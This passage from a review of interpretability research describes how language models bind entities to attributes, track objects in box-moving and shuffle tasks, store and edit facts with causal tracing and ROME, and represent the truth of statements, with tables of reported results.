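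The interchange interventions are better evidence of what the heads carry. In one prompt, a document is in Box X, a pot is in Box Y and a cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In another, a book, a cup and a computer are in Boxes A, B and C, and the question is about Box C. Copying the activity of the second and third groups of heads from the Box C prompt into the Box X prompt tends to make the model answer "cross". That is not the correct answer to either question, but the cross and the computer are both the third object in their prompts. These heads therefore mainly carry the object's position, not its name or the label of the box.

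Prakash and colleagues also inserted the output of Goat's last group of heads into Llama-7B, which raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. Goat's arithmetic training seems to have made the copied object clearer without changing the format the model stores it in.

### Pointers in stories about beliefs

A similar process appears when a model tracks what characters in a story believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container. If Bob fills his with beer and Carla then fills hers with coffee, and neither sees the other do it, the model should answer that Carla believes her container holds coffee and doesn't know what is in Bob's.

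"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" describes the computation as a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of a label, such as "second drink". One copy, the *address*, is stored with information the model may need later. The other, the *pointer*, goes to the token where the model needs it. Attention compares pointers with addresses and retrieves the information where they match.

To distinguish the pointer from the drink itself, the researchers used a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her container with tea. They copied the final token's activation from this story into the original one.

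| Layer of the edit | Model's answer | What the edit copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | coffee | nothing |
| 34 to 52 | beer | pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | tea | the drink |

The answer "beer" is wrong for both stories, and we would expect it only if the model were using a pointer to the first drink. The tea result occurred in all 80 stories tested, and the beer result was also consistent. Together these results show a strong directed change, although the researchers had picked stories that the model already answered correctly.

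In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues edited activations in the story instead of at the final token. They reversed the order of the story's two sentences, then copied each drink's activations from the reversed version to the same drink in the original. This changed the drinks' labels but not the drinks themselves, and when the edits were made in layers 33 to 38, the model answered "beer" instead of "coffee".

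So far, the task needs little understanding of beliefs, because each character knows only about their own container and the model can find the answer by matching a name and a container to a sentence. The researchers therefore added sentences saying who could see whom. When they copied in the activations at these sentences from a story in which one character can watch the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. This worked in layers 10 to 23, which suggests that the model looks up the other character's information in a further step. The experiments used only two characters, so they couldn't establish exactly what it retrieves.

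In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, the blogger jackransome then trained probes on the order labels in two parts of this process. One set of probes found a neat geometric structure, but edits showed that it had no causal role. The directions from the other set explained only part of the effect. So a probe can find a version of the order labels that the model doesn't use, even in a process that clearly uses order labels.

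### Position, name and direct pointer

Most of this evidence comes from texts with only two or three pairs. In longer lists, position becomes less reliable. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed an interchange intervention in which each of three possible signals predicts a different answer. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the final-token activation from this prompt into the original one, just before the model retrieves its answer.

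| Signal that controls the answer | What it points to in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | the second pair | jam |
| Name | the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Direct pointer | the word "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Tim's pair, as before | tea |

When the prompt contained 20 groups of items, position almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it determined only about 20 percent of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, the model Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied most closely. Many other answers came from groups near the indicated position, as if the position signal were only approximate. The name signal and the direct pointer had much of the remaining influence on the answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

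The balance between these signals also depends on the question. The model mostly relies on the name to answer "What does Tim love?" It can't use the name signal in the same way for "Who loves tea?", because attention runs only backwards, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain information about the later word "tea". The model uses the direct pointer instead.

To test whether the direct pointer is just the answer itself, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which doesn't appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they made the copy at the usual layer, but it did when they made the copy one layer later. The earlier layer therefore contains a pointer that needs a matching word in the text, and the answer itself appears only in the next layer.

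Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{name}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ptr}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that position, name and pointer select. The position term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ is greatest when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each favour exactly one group.

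After fitting the weights, they compared the formula's predictions with the model's probabilities on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The formula averaged 0.95. A rule that always follows the exact position averaged 0.44, which is lower than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. That rule is a weak baseline, however, because it allows for no uncertainty. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. The other signals therefore improve the match, but by less than the gap between 0.44 and 0.95.

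The researchers then inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The pattern stayed much the same until the filler became long. The name signal then weakened, and position became slightly more influential but less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position was almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Even in these longer texts, the facts come in identical short clauses, so the results are weak evidence about how models track people through an ordinary novel or news report.

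### An index or a description

The control over answers in these experiments is among the strongest for any representation in language models. Swapping labels changes nearly all answers to the predicted ones, far more than the best method could achieve for the countries of real cities. But a binding vector on its own doesn't describe the situation. If the label simply follows the order of the pairs, it would work as follows:

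| Order in the text | Alice's label | France's label | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in France, Bob in Thailand | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Bob in Thailand, Alice in France | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Alice in Thailand, Bob in France | 0 | 1 | no |

The first two texts describe the same situation, but their labels differ. Only the match between labels tracks the fact that Alice lives in France. The labels are like row numbers in a table, which help the model find an entry but contain none of its information. A model that uses these labels may be looking up the relevant words without combining them into a representation of where everyone is. The name signal depends less on order, since the model can use it to find Ann's drink wherever her clause appears, but the model is still retrieving an entry from the text.

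The match may not always represent a stated fact, because order signals also match when the text states no link. Some evidence suggests that labels are tied to people and not just to individual mentions of them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found that different expressions for the same person share a binding vector, though they showed this only by comparing activations.

A better test would use a text whose order conflicts with its meaning. It could name Alice and Bob, then France and Thailand, and only afterwards say that the first person lives in the second country. If labels follow the situation, Alice's label should come to match Thailand's. One of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks also lists both names before both countries, but it adds "respectively", so the first name still goes with the first country. A similar conflict arises when an object moves after the text first mentions it, and *Do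 Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B keeps no consistent record of every box's contents at the final token.

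## Objects that are moved, added and removed

A binding label can link a peach to Box 1, but the link is out of date as soon as someone takes the peach out. *State tracking* means keeping this kind of information current while a text describes changes. If $s_t$ is the situation after the $t$-th change and $x_t$ is the sentence that describes the change, then

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $f$ updates the previous situation. The formula fixes the right answer but not the method. A model could compute each situation in turn, or it could wait for a question and then work out only what it needs.

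### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test that many later studies have reused. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, with at most three objects in a box. It then describes up to 12 operations that each put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The table tracks three of the boxes through an example from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, a 2026 study by Tang, Zhao and colleagues.

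| Text so far | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2. | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The right completion names the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order. General knowledge doesn't help, because an apple is no more likely to be in Box 1 than in Box 5. Kim and Schuster also left out operations that empty a whole box, since one such sentence would reveal the box's contents regardless of what had happened before.

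A model can answer questions about an untouched box by copying the initial description. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately by the number of operations affecting the box. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) found that the original Llama 7B answered correctly for 98 percent of untouched boxes but only 4 percent of the others.

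In the 2023 study, GPT-3 mostly repeated the initial contents too. A version of GPT-3.5, which had been trained on code as well as text, still listed a box's contents correctly after seven operations in more than a quarter of cases. Kim and Schuster suspected that training on code was responsible, since a programmer has to follow the values of variables. The 2024 study supports this. Further training on code clearly improved the larger Llama 2 models and DeepSeek 7B, though it helped two smaller models only slightly. Further training on mathematics did not consistently help.

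### Emptying a beaker inside the model

These results concern only the models' answers. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, had already looked for changing states in the activations of BART and T5. Each model has an encoder that reads the whole input and a decoder that writes the output. Both had learned from large collections of ordinary text before the researchers fine-tuned them on one of two small worlds. In Alchemy, people drain, pour and mix coloured liquids in seven beakers. TextWorld is a text game with rooms, keys and containers. The models learned to write the next instruction in Alchemy, and the next action and the game's response in TextWorld. They never received the state as a training target.

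The researchers trained linear probes on the encoder's output. For Alchemy, the probes took the output for the tokens that give a beaker's initial contents, such as "the second beaker has 2 red", and predicted the beaker's contents after the latest instruction. The table shows the percentage of beakers in Alchemy, and of objects and pairs of objects in TextWorld, whose entire state the probes predicted correctly.

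| Source of the prediction | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| Probe on T5 without fine-tuning | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Assuming that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |

T5 does almost as well without fine-tuning, so most of the success comes from pretraining. But Kim and Schuster reanalysed the Alchemy results and found that 87.6 percent of the cases were trivial, because the beaker either still had its initial contents or was empty, often after a single instruction to drain it. The probe got 86.8 percent of these cases right and only 3.1 percent of the rest. The results therefore give almost no evidence that the models can combine several changes.

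The intervention is more convincing, although it also concerns empty beakers. Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts with the same initial description. The first ended with beaker 1 being emptied, and the second with beaker 2 being emptied. They took the encoder's output for the first text and replaced only the vectors at beaker 2's initial description with those from the second text. If the decoder reads the state from these vectors, it should treat both beakers as empty and avoid instructions to pour, drain or mix either. The table shows the percentage of generated instructions that were consistent with each state, first for BART and then for T5.

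| Encoding | Beaker 1 empty | Beaker 2 empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 | 20.4 / 37.9 |
| Second text | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 | 16.1 / 29.1 |
| First text with beaker 2 swapped | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 | 57.7 / 75.4 |

The swap changed the model's output in a specific direction. The decoder could still attend to the sentence that drained beaker 1, but no sentence in the edited version drained beaker 2, so the swapped vectors must have caused the model to avoid beaker 2. The vectors may encode a volume of zero, or only that the beaker should be avoided, since either would produce the same result. Swapping in vectors for a half-full beaker and checking how much the model drains would distinguish between these possibilities.

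The models' design also makes these results a poor guide to newer language models. The encoder can update the vectors at a beaker's initial description using a sentence that comes later. A model that reads only from left to right, like Llama or GPT, has finished computing those vectors before the change appears, so it has to store any new state at a later token. (The models in the intervention had also been fine-tuned on artificial text of the same kind.)

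### No running record of the boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied state changes in three left-to-right models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-70B and CodeLlama-13B, a Llama 2 model with further training on code. They reworded the box task so that every object comes before its box number, as in "The peach is in Box 1" instead of "Box 1 contains the peach". This stops the models from answering by repeating an earlier phrase.

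They first tested whether CodeLlama keeps a record of the whole situation. They trained one probe for each of the 100 possible objects to predict which box it was in, if any, from the model's representation at the final "the" of the prompt. On the objects mentioned in the text, accuracy stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. A second set of probes only had to predict whether each object was in the box named in the question, and reached an accuracy of nearly 0.9. Other probes easily identified which objects had been mentioned in the text. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

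The figure of 0.9 is only a little better than a probe would score by always answering "no". With a little over one object per box, roughly six in seven of the mentioned objects are outside any given box, so that probe would be right about 85 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues' appendix has two more informative measures. *Recall* is the share of the objects in the box that the probe finds, and *precision* is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct.

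| Where the probe reads CodeLlama's activations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Box number in an earlier operation | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 36% | 9% |
| Final "the" | 63% | 57% |

The contents of the box become much easier to read at the last token. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the model gathers the relevant objects when the question arrives, rather than updating a record after each operation. The probe may partly be reading the word the model is about to write, but this would not explain why the contents are so hard to read at earlier tokens.

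CodeLlama and Llama-3.1-70B seem to process the operations in parallel. Probes decoded the box's older and final contents in about the same layers, but were less accurate for the older contents throughout. If the models applied the operations one at a time at the last token, using a new layer for each, the older contents should have appeared in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones.

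However, the models often fail at the task in this format. CodeLlama answered 5 percent of questions correctly when one operation had affected the box, and 23 percent when two had. Many errors involved empty boxes, but leaving these out raised the scores only to 13 and 29 percent. A model that usually gets the contents wrong may have no correct record for a probe to find, though the test across layers counted only prompts that the model had answered correctly. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy after one operation rose from 29 to 91 percent, and after seven operations it was still 57 percent. The probing experiments used prompts without such examples, so the models may track boxes differently when they do the task well.

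### A tag for removed objects

Adding an object to a box works much like the static binding in the previous section. Tracing both processes showed that they share only some attention heads, but that the same subspaces carry each object's position. CodeLlama often named only the box's original objects or only the new one. It listed all the objects in only about 19 percent of prompts with one addition.

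Removal is harder to study because success means that the model doesn't name the removed object. The researchers compared the scores of possible next words with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, apparently because it made any object a more likely answer. It raised the jar's score least, so the jar fell in the ranking. The jar also fell, though by less, when the question was about another box.

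This suggested that the model puts a "removed" tag on the object. Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify, for each object and box, whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had been taken out. The probes could detect the tag both at the word "jar" and at the number 2, and were more accurate at the number. They then erased the probe's directions from the activations at one of these tokens. They counted an erasure as successful only if the model now named the jar and still named the other objects in the box.

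| Token edited in "Remove the jar from Box 2" | Can a probe read the tag? | Does erasing it bring the jar back? |
|---|---|---|
| "jar" | yes | yes, in early layers |
| "2" | yes, more accurately | no |

Erasing the tag at the box number did not bring the jar back, even across many layers at once, and neither did pushing the activation there towards "the object is still in the box". The results were similar in Llama-3.1-70B. The failed edits at the number are partly a control, since they show that erasing such directions somewhere in the sentence is not enough to bring the jar back. They are also a clear example of a representation that a probe can decode but the model seems not to use.

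A correct removal has to specify the box as well as the object, so the useful information is at the box number. The tag at "jar" only marks the jar as removed. That is enough in the original box task, because the seven boxes contain only one jar in total.

### Mistakes that the tag predicts

If the model ignores which box an object came from, it should make mistakes whenever that matters. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three such cases.

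| Case | Situation | Correct answer | Mistake the tag predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. | Box 3 contains the hat. | The hat is missing. |
| Duplicate | Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, Box 3 also contains a jar, and the pill leaves Box 0. | Box 3 contains the jar and the pill. | The pill is missing. |
| Reintroduced | The peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0 with the apple. | Box 0 contains the apple and the peach. | The peach is missing. |

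On prompts where a model made the predicted mistake, the researchers erased the tag at the object in the removal sentence and checked whether the object came back. The repair rates are for the single layer where the erasure worked best.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B, mistakes | CodeLlama-13B, repaired | Llama-3.1-70B, mistakes | Llama-3.1-70B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
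| Duplicate | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Reintroduced | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the tag plays a role in the model's mistakes. The researchers predicted the mistakes from what they had found inside the model, and the same edit that brought back correctly removed objects also repaired most of these mistakes. The repair rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer afterwards, but if the tag played no role, editing it would be unlikely to reach these rates in any layer.

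Tang and colleagues explain the last row differently. They suggest that CodeLlama fails to put the removal and the later addition in the right order, which erasing the tag can't fix. But many of these mistakes may have a simpler cause. The peach is added to a box that already holds an apple, and CodeLlama often omits either the new object or the one already there, even when the text removes nothing. Running the same prompts without the removal sentence would show how many of the mistakes the tag causes.

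Llama-3.1-70B makes this mistake on only about 1 percent of the 300 prompts, so a later addition must be able to override its removal tag. Its repair rate means little because it is based on about three prompts.

### Tracking a sequence of shuffles

Models can learn to compute the current state after every change. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small models to follow shuffles of three or five objects. Most of the models were versions of Pythia-160M already pretrained on ordinary text. Given a sequence of 100 shuffles, the models had to give the objects' order after each one.

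A model that applied one shuffle per layer would need about 100 layers. The researchers found no evidence that any model worked this way. Many used a faster method, which combines neighbouring shuffles before it knows what order the objects are in. Suppose the objects start as ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, and swapping the last two then gives BCA. Together, the swaps send the first object to the end and move the others up one place, whatever the starting order. Let $E_l(t)$ be the combined effect of the $2^l$ shuffles that end with the $t$-th. Layer $l$ computes it by joining two stretches, each half as long, from the layer before:

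$$E_l(t) = E_{l-1}(t - 2^{l-1}) \ \text{ followed by } \ E_{l-1}(t)$$

The first layer covers two shuffles, the second covers four, and the number keeps doubling, so seven layers are enough for 100. In a real model, each doubling might take more than one layer.

Other models used a shortcut first. Every shuffle is equivalent to either an odd or an even number of swaps of two objects. A model can count the odd shuffles in a few layers, and whether that count is odd or even rules out half of the possible orders. These models then combined shuffles as before to find which of the remaining orders was correct.

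In an activation patching experiment, Li, Guo and Andreas changed the first shuffle in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the first part of the sequence in one layer. The length they had to restore to recover the original answer grew roughly exponentially with the layer's depth, as the combining method predicts. The share of states that a probe could read grew in the same way. In the models with the shortcut, a probe could tell odd from even in earlier layers, and restoring too short a part often gave an order that was wrong in exactly this respect. The researchers caution that other methods could produce the same patterns.

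Which method a model learned depended partly on chance, such as the order of its training examples. Pretrained Pythia models mostly learned a method without the shortcut, but training them first to predict only "odd" or "even" made them adopt it. Models without the shortcut generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

### When the text is still there to read

Neither the box models nor the shuffle models update a state one step at a time. But the shuffle models compute the correct state at every step, while the box models seem to work out the answer only once the question is asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because the box prompts name each object that moves. The model can find the words "watch" and "Box 1" in the text when needed, so there is little need for it to store the contents of every box.

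The structure of the task supports this. If every operation names its object, then an object is wherever the last operation that mentions it put it:

$$\text{place of } o = \text{destination in the last operation that names } o$$

A removal counts as a move to nowhere. Attention can search the whole prompt for that operation. To find the contents of Box 1 in the example, the model only has to collect the objects whose latest mention puts them there. It doesn't need to know what the box held before the watch arrived. Storing the contents of all seven boxes would be unnecessary if the question concerns only one.

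Keeping a stored state up to date is also difficult for a transformer. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that information can travel forward to later tokens but never down to earlier layers. If a model computes $s_{t-1}$ in layer 10, it can't combine it with the next sentence before layer 11. Each step-by-step update therefore moves the state deeper, until the model runs out of layers. Even before that, the lower layers at later tokens can't use the state. Looking up old text avoids both problems. The combining method makes running out of layers much less of a problem, as Mozer and colleagues acknowledge, but it works only for changes that a model can merge into a simpler one.

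They use a guessing game to illustrate what can go wrong when there is nothing to look up. They asked a fast version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It said the number was below 41 and then said it was above 70. The secret number never appeared in the text, and the model apparently never stored one. But this is weak evidence for the explanation, because the model could have used its earlier replies, which were in the text, to stay consistent. In another game, a version of Gemini 3 that writes out its reasoning chose 42 and then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

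Operations that don't name the objects are a better test. Kim and Schuster included some prompts with instructions of the form "Move contents of Box 2 to Box 1". The result depends on what was in Box 2 at that moment, so finding the last mention of each object is no longer enough. If a model stored a record of every box, the new wording should add little difficulty. GPT-3.5 beat a strong guessing baseline after a few operations, but its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as the number of operations grew. A fine-tuned T5 that had been nearly perfect on the ordinary task did slightly worse with the new instruction, almost always because of the unnamed contents. Both results are what the explanation predicts, but they also show that these models can sometimes work out contents that the instruction doesn't name.

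*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes a closer comparison, using prompts that give several variables starting values and then change them. In one version, some changes swap two variables. A matched version instead states the value that the variable would have received from the swap. Both versions have the same number of variables and make changes in the same places, but only the second lets a model find the answer by looking for the last assignment.

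Two pretrained 7-billion-parameter models got about 90 percent right in their best format when the text gave the values. With swaps, they did no better than guessing among the five options. Four newer models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) also did well when the text gave the values. With swaps, or with changes that add to a variable's current value, they fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

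We would expect this pattern from models that depend on finding answers in the text. But swaps also require more computation, whatever method a model uses, and the study didn't examine the models' internals. Small transformers trained directly on the swaps did not fully learn them, even at the lengths they were trained on. Networks that carry a state forward from token to token learned them at those lengths, so part of the difficulty probably comes from the transformer's design.

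The shuffle experiments show that available text is only part of the explanation. Those models could also attend to every earlier shuffle, but they computed the state after each one because their training required them to report it. The early shuffles also still mattered for the final answer, whereas in the box task a later mention of an object makes the earlier ones irrelevant. Available text therefore seems to make a stored state unnecessary for some tasks, but it doesn't prevent a model from learning one. Ordinary pretraining gives a weaker incentive to learn one, since few texts list where everything is after each sentence.

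Tang and colleagues' probes could test this explanation directly on prompts that move the contents of a box without naming them. If models store a state only when they can't look up the answer, the contents of all the boxes should be easier to read on these prompts before the question arrives. If the contents remain hard to read but the models still answer correctly, the models must be working backwards through the moves after the question arrives.

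## Stored facts and the truth of statements

In the box tasks, the prompt supplies every fact, but a model that says where the Eiffel Tower stands has to get the answer from its weights. Some researchers have tried to find and rewrite such stored facts, and others have looked for a representation of whether a statement is true. A model could use either the stored fact or the representation of truth to judge the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", but editing one should have different consequences from editing the other.

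| Edit | Where is the Eiffel Tower? | "It is in Rome." True? | "It is in Paris." True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | no | yes |
| Stored city changed to Rome | Rome | yes | no |
| Rome sentence marked as true | Paris | yes | yes |

### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that compares three runs of one prompt. In the first, GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually ruins the answer. The third run repeats the second but restores a single activation $h$ from the first. The effect of that activation is

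$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{noise},\,h\text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP's output brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the fact when the model reaches the end of the subject, and that attention later copies it to the final token.

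The noise hides which building the prompt is about, so restoring an activation might work only because it gives the model the name again. To check this, the researchers kept the later MLPs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, so the name alone is not enough and the MLPs have to add something to it.

### Rewriting the fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues changed the weights of one MLP with a method called ROME. It treats a matrix $W$ in the MLP as a lookup table. A vector $k$ that identifies the subject goes in, and a vector $v$ with what the model recalls about the subject comes out. The researchers search for a new vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer without changing what kind of thing it takes the subject to be. They then set

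$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $k_*$ identifies the edited subject and $C$ records how these vectors vary across ordinary text. The new matrix turns $k_*$ into exactly $v_*$. For any other subject $k$, the output changes by

$$(\hat W - W)\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

so a subject whose vector resembles that of the Space Needle receives part of the edit too.

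On a standard set of 10,000 facts, ROME raised the share of required answers from 22.2 to 99.8 percent. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6 percent, so a high success rate doesn't confirm the tracing results. ROME's edits both carried over to new wordings of a fact and left other subjects mostly unchanged, while the rival methods did only one or the other.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing results for individual facts predict where edits succeed. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They traced each fact through the layers, then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model,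 the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. On average, ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the largest possible change at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But such uniform success also means that a successful edit doesn't prove where a fact was stored. Many facts traced to layers 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 almost always changed facts. A likely reason is that later layers read a running sum from the residual stream, so a new value can work wherever it is added, provided that this happens before those layers read it.

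Hase and colleagues also designed an edit that matches causal tracing more closely, which makes the model give the right answer even when noise is added to the subject. The edit's success depended on the tracing effect, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. Causal tracing is therefore reasonable evidence about which activations carry a fact through the model, but poor evidence about which weights to change.

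### One linear formula per relation

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) asks how simple the step from subject to answer is. For one relation, such as the country a city is in, the paper approximates the whole computation as

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

Here $s$ is the activation at the subject and $o$ is the activation from which the model predicts the answer. $W$ and $b$ are the same for every subject. The formula often gives the same answer as GPT-J, but not for every relation. GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method in the paper reproduces more than 6 percent of those answers.

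The causal test runs the formula backwards. To change the answer from $o$ to $o'$, it adds

$$\Delta s = W^{+}(o' - o)$$

to the subject's activation, where $W^{+}$ approximately inverts $W$. These edits tended to succeed for the relations that the formula also approximates well. This is a directed change, and the direction comes from the model's own computation and not from a probe. But each relation has its own $W$, so a successful edit of a city's country doesn't show that questions about its currency depend on the same information.

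### Swapping an intermediate step

A model can name the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling Texas's capital. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed the features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The prompt names neither state, so the edit can't have worked by changing how the model read a word. However, the features come from a second network that only approximates the model, and the model also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The changed answer doesn't show that the same edit would change other answers about the state.

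Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested several questions, though with the country named in the prompt. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma 2 2B into features, then grouped features in neighbouring layers that become active on the same tokens. This gave a group for each of ten countries and one for each kind of question. To replace China with Nigeria, they set the features in China's group to zero and raised those in Nigeria's. When asked about the language of China, the model then answered "English" with a probability of 71 percent, and the next most likely answers were Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo.

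The table shows how often these swaps gave the expected answer. The other two tasks were translating English words and changing the form of verbs, for example to the past tense.

| Task | Country or word swapped | Kind of question swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

Swapping the country changed the model's answer about the capital in 98 percent of cases, the currency in 93 percent and the language in 96 percent. This is strong evidence of a shared variable, since the researchers used the same group of features for all three questions. But most of a country's features are already active in the first layer, so the swap may amount to replacing the word "China" with "Nigeria". In that case, the shared variable would represent which country the question is about, and the swap would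 leave the stored facts about both countries unchanged.

### Facts that follow from an edit

If the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome, it would also be in Italy and its visitors would need to speak Italian, but its height would stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such consequences and found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) examined the opposite problem, edits that change facts they should not, and attributed it to correlations between the model's representations. This can happen with ROME, for example, because its formula applies part of each edit to any subject with a similar $k$.

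When an edit changes a model's answer about the city but not its answer about the country, the edit may have changed only the wording of the first answer. Or it may have changed the stored city, while the model recalls the country without using the city. In the second case, the city is not a shared variable even in the unedited model. The 2026 edits to the current year are hard to interpret for the same reason.

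Deng and colleagues' country swaps changed several answers together. The swaps replaced the subject of the question, so every fact about the new country was already in the weights. Weight editing is harder because it has to make a new combination of facts consistent.

### Three ways to find a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation for why a model that only predicts text would represent truth. It suggests that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so representing whether the preceding text is true helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer transformer trained on artificial text with this pattern first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

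Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran the best-known causal test. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger, along with negated and combined versions. Patching showed that Llama-2 13B's judgement of a statement depends strongly on the activations at the statement's last word and full stop. The researchers then looked for a truth direction at these tokens in three ways:

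- Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates true from false statements.
- The mean difference is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.
- Contrast-consistent search uses pairs of opposite statements and needs no labels.

For the intervention, the model read two labelled examples and a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". The researchers added the direction to make a false statement look true, or subtracted it to do the reverse. If $D$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect of the first edit is

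$$\frac{D_{\text{false, edited}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

This measure equals 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if the edit makes the model label false statements as true with the same confidence as it labels true statements as true. In the table, the first number is for edits from false to true and the second is for edits from true to false.

| Direction learned from | Method | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
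|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
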